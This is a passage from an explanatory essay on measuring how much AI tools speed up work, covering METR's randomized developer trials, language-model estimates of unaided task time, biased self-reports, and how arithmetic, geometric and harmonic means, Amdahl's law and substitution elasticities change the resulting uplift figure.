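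The chain gives exactly 10 partly because people return to the mix they started with. If they finish by doing one X and three Y, the ending-mix figure for the second link becomes 7.75, and the chain of geometric means gives 11.9. If they finish with three X and one Y, it gives 7.7. Every task is still exactly 10 times as fast as before, so both figures are wrong, though much closer than 3.3 or 30. Measurement errors also build up. If each of ten links overstates the improvement by 10%, the product is 2.6 times too high.

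Nordhaus had to chain-link his computing series because no single test suited both an adding machine and a computer from 2006. He measured early machines by how fast they added, mid-century computers by a formula that included memory and the speed of input and output, and modern ones by suites of programs such as compilers, chess and fluid dynamics. To check for drift, he had a 1.7 GHz personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications and compared its performance directly with hand calculation. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by the direct comparison and 410 billion times by the chained series, a small difference over a gain that large.

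The check covered only arithmetic, and the formula behind the direct figure also gave credit for memory. Nordhaus thought the chained series probably understated progress, because the programs in the modern tests would have been impossible a century earlier. He also found that, for the same 30 computers, one set of tests showed performance for a given price improving by 38% a year and another showed 24%. Neither publisher could explain the difference. These are logarithmic rates, so if the gap lasted ten years, the two chains would differ by a factor of four.

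Nordhaus's chain of comparisons probably drifted little because computers got faster at most kinds of calculation at similar rates. Between 1900 and 1978, his index grew at almost the same rate as the speed of addition alone. When every task speeds up equally in each link, the mix of tasks doesn't matter and the chain doesn't drift. AI tools improve much more unevenly, so a chain of model-to-model comparisons is riskier than his. One safeguard is to repeat a few direct comparisons across several generations of models, as he did with arithmetic, while people can still do the work with the older tools.

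## Measuring the speedup on each task

A speedup compares how long a task takes with and without AI, but a person can do a task for the first time only once. For example, a programmer who has found a bug with AI can't go back and look for it without AI. Researchers therefore record one of the two times and estimate the other. They may randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and compare the average times, have a language model read a record of the work and estimate how long a person would have needed alone, or ask the person for an estimate.

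### Assigning tasks at random

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and where possible split the bigger ones into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with language models built in. They recorded their screens, reported their working time and received $150 an hour.

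The developers described their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what the study counted. Other trials had counted lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, since it may write longer code or encourage people to split one change into several.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), a speedup of 0.84. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning, who forecast cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

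The screen recordings suggest some reasons for the slowdown. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had often done before. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of the time. Speedups therefore differed quite a lot between tasks even in this small trial, but the subgroups are too small for precise figures.

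With only 16 developers, the size of the overall slowdown is uncertain too. The published interval, which treats the tasks as independent, already had a lower end close to zero, and it became somewhat wider when the researchers resampled developers as well as tasks. The trial is much stronger evidence against the large savings that the developers and experts had forecast than it is for a slowdown.

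### The average behind the 19%

Becker and colleagues did not simply divide one average time by the other. They fitted a regression to the logarithms of the times:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is how long task $i$ took, $A_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty, $\delta$ is its coefficient, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error term. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast. The corresponding ratio of times is $e^{\beta}$, which was 1.19.

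Including the forecasts made a large difference. On average, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed, before any adjustment. But by chance, the coin flips had assigned AI to slightly harder tasks. Those tasks were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Adjusting the raw figure in proportion to the forecasts reduces it to a little over 20%.

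Averaging the logarithms of speedups gives their geometric mean, in which halving a ten-minute task counts as much as halving a ten-hour one. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour task to 15 minutes and does nothing for a nine-hour task. The speedups are 4 and 1, and their geometric mean is 2. But the total time falls only from 10 hours to 9.25, an uplift of 1.08. A log regression on many such pairs would give an estimate near 2.

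The two averages agree if AI changes every task by the same factor. Becker and colleagues state the more general condition that the unexplained part, $\varepsilon_i$, must not depend on the forecast or on whether the developer could use AI. Tools with very uneven speedups will usually break this condition. This probably mattered less in METR's trial, because the tasks averaged about two hours and the other formulas the researchers tried also showed a slowdown. Still, the 19% is a typical proportional change per task, which may differ from the change in a developer's total weekly hours.

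### The second trial

In August 2025, METR (2026) started another experiment with the same design. It included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them newer and smaller than that trial's. By the time it began, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which carry out long sequences of coding steps without help.

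| Group | Change in task time with AI | Interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The returning developers give the closest comparison between the two periods, and their result changed from a slowdown to an apparent speedup. But both new intervals include a speedup of zero, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement.

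Part of the reason is that many developers now refuse to work without AI. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Leaving out a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial measures a speedup of exactly 1, no matter how carefully METR randomizes which tasks allow AI.

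METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably gave reluctant developers less reason to join. Some participants were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly gave up on the slow ones, the average time for AI-disallowed tasks would come out too low, which would again make the speedup look smaller than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

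Most of these problems probably make the measured speedup too low, but differences in quality may not. Some developers said the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in the tests and documentation they wrote.

One possible remedy is to assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then gain nothing by holding back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the study would compare dozens of developers instead of hundreds of tasks. METR is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks, which it used in a later pilot with two Anthropic models.

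### Differences between tasks in the second trial

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for tasks that AI sped up more than others. TFD estimated that AI cut task times by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. In a model with a separate effect for each developer, the largest estimated saving was 25%.

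TFD did not report how uncertain its estimates were. It also chose the one-hour cut-off after trying several, leaning towards one that produced a large difference, so the gap between 5% and 12% may partly be luck. On the other hand, sorting tasks by forecast speedup might have shown a clearer difference, as it did in the first trial. The cut-off sorts them by minutes saved, so a half-hour task can never qualify, even if AI does nearly all of it, while a ten-hour task qualifies with a saving of 10%.

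TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and developers. It assumed that the trial had missed half of them and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave an overall time saving of about 20%, a speedup of 1.25. Half is probably too high, since METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back *some* tasks. But AI saves 90% of the time on the job that takes two hours with it and 20 without, far more than TFD could find on any task in the sample. The correction could therefore be too high or too low, and TFD does not offer it as a best guess.

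### Having a language model estimate the missing time

If a language model can estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, a study doesn't need anyone to work without AI. Anthropic tested this method before applying it to its 100,000 conversations. It gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. Claude's result is fairly good given that only the developers knew the projects.

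However, Claude's time estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes by hand and 5 with AI, a speedup of 2. If Claude estimates 30 minutes by hand, the speedup appears to be 6. For long tasks, the speedup appears smaller than it is. The median time saving across Anthropic's conversations was 84%, a speedup of about 6, whereas the company cites randomised trials that found savings of 14% to 56%, and one that found a slowdown. The trials' use of older models may explain part of the gap, as may work that people did outside the chat.

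METR applied a more careful version to its own staff in February. Amy Deng, who ran the study, collected 5,305 transcripts that seven technical employees had produced with Claude Code in January. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions, but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results. Its instructions were to exclude failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and the repair of trivial mistakes that only the agent would have made.

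Deng measured the time with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. Dividing the time without AI by the time with AI gave each person a daily saving of between about 1.5 and 13 times.

Deng checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. Four employees made 26 of these for their own transcripts, and one person made the other eight from the finished code changes and task descriptions alone. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But the correlation would be just as high if GPT-5 had doubled every estimate, which would also double every speedup. GPT-5 gave longer times than the people did in most of the 34 cases, and the human figures were also estimates,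 since nobody had timed the work being done by hand. If GPT-5's estimates were twice as long as they should be, the speedups would range from 0.75 to 6.5. The study can therefore distinguish a person who saves almost nothing from one who works ten times as fast, but it can't show whether the person at the bottom of the range gained anything.

Deng treats the savings as a soft upper limit on uplift for several reasons. People use Claude Code on jobs they expect it to do well, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their work. Some of the jobs were extras they would have skipped without AI, yet the calculation counts all the hours these would have taken by hand. Employees are faster at their own specialities than the general engineer GPT-5 had to imagine. And GPT-5 judged each transcript alone, so it could count a success that a later session undid. The limit is soft because some gains might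 lie outside the transcripts, for instance if someone saved even more time by using AI for writing. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

The person with the largest savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may have produced the savings near the top of the range, and METR's trials could have missed this gain because developers worked through tasks one at a time. But someone running several agents may also give them less important work, and a sample of seven people is too small to show which explanation matters more.

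The estimates also depend on which model makes them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had three models estimate how long each of 7,524 code changes to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken without AI. The models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 or more. But on the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

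Epoch AI used the middle estimate to find days on which one of 41 core contributors did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. The share of such days rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. If the estimates were 2.5 times too long, a day estimated at 24 hours would contain less than ten hours of work, which some engineers could do without AI. The rise over time is more reliable than the level, provided the models' errors did not grow as the code changed. Like Deng, Epoch AI treats its figures only as an upper limit on the time saved.

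### Asking the people who did the work

After METR's first trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their task times by 20%, but it had actually lengthened them by 19%. Their estimate implies a speedup of 1.25, about 1.5 times the actual figure of 0.84. They had forecast a 24% cut at the start, so weeks of practice had barely changed their view.

The factor of 1.5 may not hold for other surveys, because it comes from 16 developers using the tools of early 2025. In May, METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Dividing by 1.5 would lower the median speedup in METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers from 3 to 2, but the error may be quite different for people who run agents all day.

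Developers can misreport even simple facts. In the first trial, only one developer reported more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and AI seemed to cut that developer's task times by about 25%, which suggested that practice might help. After publication, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the experienced group reduced the group's time saving to roughly zero.

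Laboratory work on much shorter tasks may help explain such errors. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group was timed doing them. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on average, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 60 seconds without AI and 70 with it.

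People predicted their unaided times well, estimating 99 seconds when the actual time was 94. But they expected to take 43 seconds with AI and actually took 86. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds. Experience with AI did not correct this error. In a further experiment, participants who had just been required to use AI were more likely than those who had worked alone to think it was faster, and they chose it for 45% of the next tasks, compared with 28% for the other group.

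Writing a prompt takes up a smaller share of a two-hour task than of a one-minute one, so these numbers don't apply to professional work, though the pattern may. People answering a survey about AI might have a fair idea of how long a job would have taken without it, but forget some of the time they spent on prompts, waiting and corrections. Transcripts can supply a record of the time spent with AI, which would remove that part of the error.

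Self-reports don't always give the highest figure. Deng asked several METR employees how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, and every answer was below GPT-5's main estimate. They know about the 2025 result, which may have made them cautious, but the comparison also supports Deng's view that GPT-5's estimates tend to be too high.

The wider literature on programming tools shows the same pattern. In the systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) found that reported effects were often positive, but more so for what people perceived than for what researchers measured objectively or tested statistically. The review counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five.

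Self-reports can still help to compare tasks. In METR's first trial, developers misjudged AI's average effect, but it slowed them least on the tasks for which they had forecast the largest time savings. The model judges' rankings of the tasks also agreed, though their estimates of the hours differed. Either source could help researchers choose which tasks to test in a proper experiment.

### Checking a published speedup

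The tasks missing from a study often show whether its estimate is too high or too low. METR's second trial lacked many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so its estimate is probably low. Transcripts leave out tasks for which people didn't think AI was worth using, so estimates based on them are too high when applied to a whole job. These omissions probably explain some of the difference between the trial, which found speedups of 1.04 and 1.22, and a transcript study from the same winter, which found 1.5 to 13. METR's first trial also covered only part of a developer's work. It left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, and the developers said that their tasks were smaller than usual.

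A study should also check whether the work was equally good with and without AI. In METR's trials, developers submitted their changes for the project's normal review and included the time they spent on corrections afterwards. In the first trial, these corrections took 15 minutes per task with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. Timing the work only until the code passes automated tests can give a badly wrong estimate of the speedup. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

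Suppose a change takes two hours by hand, while AI takes half an hour to produce one that passes the tests, for an apparent speedup of 4. If half of the AI's changes then need another hour of repair, the average time is an hour and the speedup is 2. AI may also improve the work. Developers in the first trial wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. The extra code might have been more features and tests, or the code might just have been longer, and this increase too could be due to chance.

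Waiting time is the easiest to overlook. METR asked developers to report only active time, which excluded, for example, three days spent waiting for a reviewer. It included time spent watching the AI, which took up about 4% of the working time in the recordings. Whether waiting counts matters far more with agents. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and the agent runs alone for 50 minutes. The speedup is 12 if the study counts only the developer's active time and 2 if it counts all the time until the task is finished.

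The figure of 12 is right only if the developer does something equally useful during the 50 minutes of waiting. One developer in the first trial spent such waits on Twitter. Deng's ten-minute windows count attention only when the person types, so half an hour spent reading the agent's code may add nothing to the time with AI, while one short message adds a full ten minutes. For a customer with a deadline, the time that matters is the whole hour.

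## Averaging very unequal speedups

Once each task has a speedup, the speedups still have to be combined into one figure. In the invented week, they are 1,000 for arithmetic, 4 for coding, 1.5 for writing and 1 for meetings. Their ordinary average is 252, but the week's work takes half as long as before, which is an uplift of 2.00. The two figures differ only because of how the speedups are averaged.

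### Three averages of one week

The ordinary mean, which mathematicians call the arithmetic mean, adds the numbers and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies $n$ numbers together and takes the $n$th root. The harmonic mean is $n$ divided by the sum of the numbers' reciprocals. Each has a weighted version, in which the weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and $g_j$ is the speedup on task $j$:

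$$\text{ordinary} = \sum_j w_j g_j \qquad \text{geometric} = \prod_j g_j^{\,w_j} \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j / g_j}$$

The table below applies them to the week, first with equal weights and then with each task weighted by its share of the old 40 hours. In the last column, the tool does arithmetic a billion times faster instead of a thousand times faster, and the other speedups are unchanged.

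| Mean | Equal weights | Weighted by old hours | Weighted, arithmetic a billion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 252 | 102 | 100 million |
| Geometric | 8.8 | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| Harmonic | 2.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The ordinary mean adds up the speedups themselves, so the speedup of 1,000 dominates the result. The geometric mean in effect adds up their logarithms, which greatly reduces the influence of the 1,000, but a single speedup can still raise the mean without limit. The harmonic mean adds up the time each task still takes, so increasing a speedup from a thousand to a billion barely changes the mean.

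The harmonic mean of the speedups, weighted by old hours, equals total old time divided by total new time, which is how the week's uplift of 2.00 was calculated. Averaging the shares of time saved gives the same result. The tool saves 99.9% of the time on arithmetic, 75% on coding, a third on writing and nothing on meetings. Weighted by old hours, the average saving is 49.99%, and 1/(1 − 0.4999) is 2.00.

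The ordinary mean of the speedups can also give 2.00, but only if the weights are hours spent with the tool. If a timesheet records those hours, it will show 0.004 hours of arithmetic, four of coding, and eight each of writing and meetings, for a total of 20.004. The mean with these weights is 2.00 because multiplying the new hours by the speedups recovers the old hours. The two uplifts for METR's researcher with a half-and-half day, 2.5 and 1.6, differ because the first is an ordinary mean weighted by new hours and the second is a harmonic mean weighted by old hours.

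The 102 in the table comes from mixing the two methods. The calculation counts each hour of arithmetic with the tool as 1,000 hours of hand calculation, as if the person still spent a tenth of their time on arithmetic.

Equal weights count a program that runs for three seconds as much as one that runs for three days, as *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) points out. They also make the average depend on how the work is divided into tasks. If someone splits the arithmetic into two hours of adding and two of multiplying, both at a speedup of 1,000, the list has five tasks instead of four. The equally weighted geometric mean rises from 8.8 to 22.7 and the ordinary mean from 252 to 401, even though the work is the same. The weighted means don't change. There is no agreed way to divide work into tasks, so this alone is a good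 reason to distrust an unweighted average of speedups.

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer engineers have argued about these averages for forty years, because they rate machines by running many programs and want a single score. Two machines and two programs are enough to show the problem. Machine A takes one hour on the first program and 10 hours on the second, while machine B takes 10 hours on the first and one hour on the second.

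Dividing B's times by A's gives 10 and 0.1. The ordinary mean of these is 5.05, so B looks 5.05 times slower than A. Dividing A's times by B's gives 0.1 and 10, so now A looks 5.05 times slower than B. Yet both machines need 11 hours to run the two programs. The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1, whichever machine's times we divide by, and this consistency is its main advantage. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommended the geometric mean for results normalized to a reference machine.

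Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith, a computer architect, started from the premise that the ultimate measure of a computer's performance is the time it takes to do a given amount of work. His example has three computers and two programs, and each program does 100 million calculations.

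| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Ordinary mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The speeds are in millions of calculations per second. The ordinary mean makes Computer 1 look about ten times as fast as the other two, although Computer 1 takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 to finish. The geometric mean is the same for Computers 1 and 2, though one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean is consistent with the total times.

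Computers 1 and 2 differ by the same ratios as machines A and B, a factor of 10 in each direction. The geometric mean depends only on these ratios, so it gives the same result for both pairs. It was right about A and B only because the hours happened to balance. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement that uses the same figures, calculates that Computers 1 and 2 would tie if someone ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

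Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace with two programs, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor Y takes 10 and 80 units of time on them, and processor X takes 20 and 40. Y is faster than X by the weighted geometric mean of the times (23.0 against 26.4) but slower by the weighted average (38 against 28). Smith proposed adding up the times and then dividing by a reference machine's total.

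The industry did not take this advice. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose test suites server buyers use to compare processors, still uses the geometric mean in the suites it released in May (SPEC, 2026). For each program, the score is the time on a reference machine, a server with a 2019 processor, divided by the time on the machine under test. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds on a program that plays Othello and the tested system took 2,956, for a ratio of 12.70. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. SPEC points out that the choice of reference machine does not affect how any two systems compare. With an equally weighted harmonic or ordinary mean, it could.

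In a 2024 paper whose title begins *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, the computer scientist Lieven Eeckhout recommends the harmonic mean, calculated for either equal work or equal time on each program. "Equal time" means that every program runs for the same time on the baseline machine. For the invented week, the equal-time version gives the 2.1 in the first table, which would be the exact uplift for someone who had split the old week evenly between the four tasks.

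In *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, Nematallah (2026) replied that this assumes the programs run back to back, so that a second saved on any of them is equally valuable. SPEC's programs don't represent anyone's actual workload. One takes 503 seconds on a particular server and another takes 113, but the first isn't 4.5 times as important. Nematallah argues that the geometric mean is right if a 10% improvement should count equally on every program. If every second saved should count equally, the right choice is the harmonic mean weighted by the original running times.

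Nematallah's defence fits a test suite whose lengths are arbitrary, but not a person's week, where the tasks run back to back and the 16 hours of coding reflect how much coding there was to do. When the hours have been measured, there is no reason to treat the tasks as equally important. Without measured hours, the geometric mean still has a weighting problem, because giving every program the same exponent is itself a choice of weights.

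The choice of mean can also depend on whether the comparison has a natural baseline. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike (2026)*, a study of how fast programs run after AI models have repaired them, uses the geometric mean because it treats every repair equally, including the human one. With that mean, swapping the numerator and denominator of each ratio doesn't change the conclusion. The study notes that related studies use the harmonic mean because they compare everything with a fixed expert solution. Uplift is closer to the second case, since the person without the tool is the obvious baseline.

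The choice of average can change which AI model ranks first. *Accelerate Bench (2026)*, a test of how much AI agents can speed up existing programs, reports that Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes first on a score that ranks models in the same order as the harmonic mean, with wrong or slower answers counted as a speedup of 1.

### Amdahl's law

The harmonic mean of a week has a ceiling. Computer engineers know it from Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on machines with several processors, which can share out some parts of a program but have to run the rest one step at a time. Let $p$ be the fraction of the original time that the improvement affects and $g$ the speedup on that fraction. The rest, $1-p$, takes as long as before, so

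$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/g}$$

As $g$ grows, $p/g$ falls towards zero and the overall speedup approaches, but never exceeds, $1/(1-p)$. Nematallah points out that the formula is a weighted harmonic mean with two terms. The calculation for the week above used the general version, which allows any number of parts.

Arithmetic took up a tenth of the old week, so a tool that only made arithmetic instantaneous would have an uplift of 1/0.9, or 1.11. Making coding instantaneous as well would raise the uplift to 2.00. If everything except meetings became instantaneous, the uplift would be 5, because meetings took eight of the 40 hours.

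The choice of mean matters little when speedups are modest, as in many of the classic trials of AI tools, which found average speedups below 2. Smith plotted the three means for two programs, one of which always runs at a speed of 1. When the other runs at 2, the ordinary mean is 1.5, the geometric 1.41 and the harmonic 1.33. When it runs at 1,000, they are 500.5, 31.6 and 2.00. Coding agents that save 90% of the time on some jobs and nothing on others are much closer to Smith's second case.

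Amdahl's limit assumes that the slow and fast parts of the work stay in fixed proportions, however fast the fast part becomes. That is a safe assumption for a computer program but a doubtful one for a person, who can write more code when coding takes a quarter as long, and perhaps do less of something else.

### How readily one task replaces another

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is larger when extra output of one kind more easily makes up for missing output of another. Kwa gives the examples of left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, and butter and margarine, where either will do. At $\sigma = 0$, the person needs the tasks in fixed proportions, as with shoes.

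To turn this into an uplift, measure the amount of each task, $x_j$, relative to the old week, so that every $x_j$ was 1 before the tool. A standard formula for the value of the week's output is then

$$Y = \Big[\sum_j s_j \, x_j^{\,\rho}\Big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $s_j$ is the task's share of the old hours. Economists call it a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. The old week has a value of 1, so $Y$ after the tool arrives is the uplift in value, the factor by which the worth of the person's output rises.

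With the tool, a person who gives task $j$ a share $h_j$ of the week produces $x_j = g_j h_j / s_j$. They now choose the shares, which must add up to 1, to make $Y$ as large as possible. At the best choice, moving a minute from one task to another gains nothing, and working through the algebra gives

$$h_j = \frac{s_j \, g_j^{\,\sigma-1}}{\sum_k s_k \, g_k^{\,\sigma-1}}$$

Putting these shares back into $Y$ gives the formula that Kwa used to interpret Anthropic's figures on code output, extended here to any number of tasks:

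$$\text{uplift in value} = \Big[\sum_j s_j \, g_j^{\,\sigma-1}\Big]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

The harmonic, geometric and ordinary means are all cases or limits of this formula, each with a different assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another. At $\sigma = 0$ the exponent is −1 and the formula gives the harmonic mean, weighted by old hours. At $\sigma = 2$ the exponent is 1 and it gives the ordinary mean. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula divides by zero, but its result approaches the geometric mean as $\sigma$ approaches 1.

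For the invented week, it shows the following uplifts and how the person would divide the same 40 hours once they had the tool.

| $\sigma$ | Uplift in value | Arithmetic, hours | Coding, hours | Writing, hours | Meetings, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 3.92 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 102 | 39.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

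In the first row, the person does exactly twice as much of everything, including meetings. In the third, they keep their old timetable, so they still spend four hours on arithmetic but do a thousand times as many sums. The last row is absurd, because in very few jobs could someone spend 39 hours a week on sums and five minutes in meetings and produce output really worth 102 times as much as before.

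Changes in how people spend their time can help estimate $\sigma$, because hours are observable even when value isn't. Calculators did not lead accountants to spend most of the week adding, so $\sigma$ between arithmetic and the rest of an accountant's work is presumably well below 1. If a researcher's coding hours fall after AI speeds up coding, that also points to a $\sigma$ below 1, and if they rise, to one above 1. This inference assumes that people divide their time well, rather than according to habit, fun or a manager's instructions.

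Dividing time badly reduces the uplift more at some elasticities than at others. Sticking to the old hours would lower it from 102 to 20.5 if $\sigma$ were 2, but only from 2.38 to 2.00 if $\sigma$ were 0.5. So someone who has just been given the tool and hasn't yet rearranged their week should show a smaller gain than the formula implies.

Amdahl's limit survives in a weaker form for every $\sigma$ below 1. If a single task with an old share $s$ becomes instantaneous and the others don't change, the uplift in value can't exceed

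$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-s}\Big)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

For a task that took half the week, the ceiling on the uplift is 2 at $\sigma = 0$ and 4 at $\sigma = 0.5$. At $\sigma = 0.9$ it is 1,024, which is too high to matter in practice, and at $\sigma = 1$ and above there is no ceiling. In the invented week, raising the speedup on arithmetic from a thousand to a billion moves the uplift from 2.38 to 2.40 at $\sigma = 0.5$, from 3.92 to 15.6 at $\sigma = 1$, and from 102 to 100 million at $\sigma = 2$.

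So Kwa's example of multiplication and novel-writing can support almost any figure for the overall speedup. People who think the overall speedup is obviously small are assuming that the two tasks hardly replace each other. That seems right to me for a novelist, but less clear for a civilisation that has found many new uses for multiplication.

### Hulten's theorem and large changes

Economists meet the same problem when they ask how much a better technology in one industry adds to a whole economy. The usual starting point is a theorem from Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. For an efficient economy it gives

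$$d \ln \text{TFP} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d \ln A_i$$

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all the inputs used to produce it. $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks (2025)* gives a simple example in which a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive and total output falls by 2%.

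This is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the elasticity $\sigma$. The same holds for one person's week. Differentiating the substitution formula shows that a small proportional speedup on a task raises the uplift by that proportion times the task's current share of the person's time, whatever the value of $\sigma$. If arithmetic takes a tenth of the week and a tool makes it 1.1 times as fast, with nothing else changed, the week's uplift is 1.0092 by the harmonic mean, 1.0096 by the geometric mean and 1.0100 by the ordinary mean.

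Large speedups change the time shares as they happen. At $\sigma = 0$, arithmetic's share of the week shrinks from 10% to almost nothing as its speedup grows to 1,000, so each doubling adds less uplift than the one before. Applying Hulten's theorem with the original 10% share throughout gives an uplift of $1000^{0.1} \approx 2.00$ from arithmetic alone, while the maximum under Amdahl's law is 1.11.

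Using the old shares throughout gives the weighted geometric mean, which is exact only at $\sigma = 1$, because the shares then stay constant. Cunningham and Whitfill describe $\sigma = 1$ as the assumption that people do 1% more of a task when the time it takes falls by 1%. In their version, each task's gain is its old hours times the logarithm of its speedup. By that measure, the four hours of arithmetic account for about half of the week's total gain, more than the 16 hours of coding.

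Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show what Hulten's theorem misses. They compare Walmart with electricity generation, each of which has sales of about 4% of American GDP. The theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would have the same effect on output, but losing much of the electricity supply would do more harm than losing much of Walmart, because so little can replace electricity. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, allowing for the change in oil's share of spending raised the estimated loss of world output from 0.23% to 0.61%.

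When industries are hard to substitute for one another, the correction increases the losses from bad shocks and reduces the gains from good ones. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this reduced American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, as spending moved towards industries that improved slowly. Something similar happens in the $\sigma = 0$ row of the invented week, where meetings grow from eight hours to 16 because they are the part the tool can't speed up.

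Their approach is to add a second term to Hulten's approximation. For the substitution formula, the equivalent is

$$\ln(\text{uplift}) \approx \sum_j s_j \ln g_j + \frac{\sigma - 1}{2} \, \mathrm{Var}(\ln g)$$

where the variance measures how widely the logarithms of the speedups spread, weighted by old hours. If all tasks speed up equally, the variance is zero and $\sigma$ doesn't matter.

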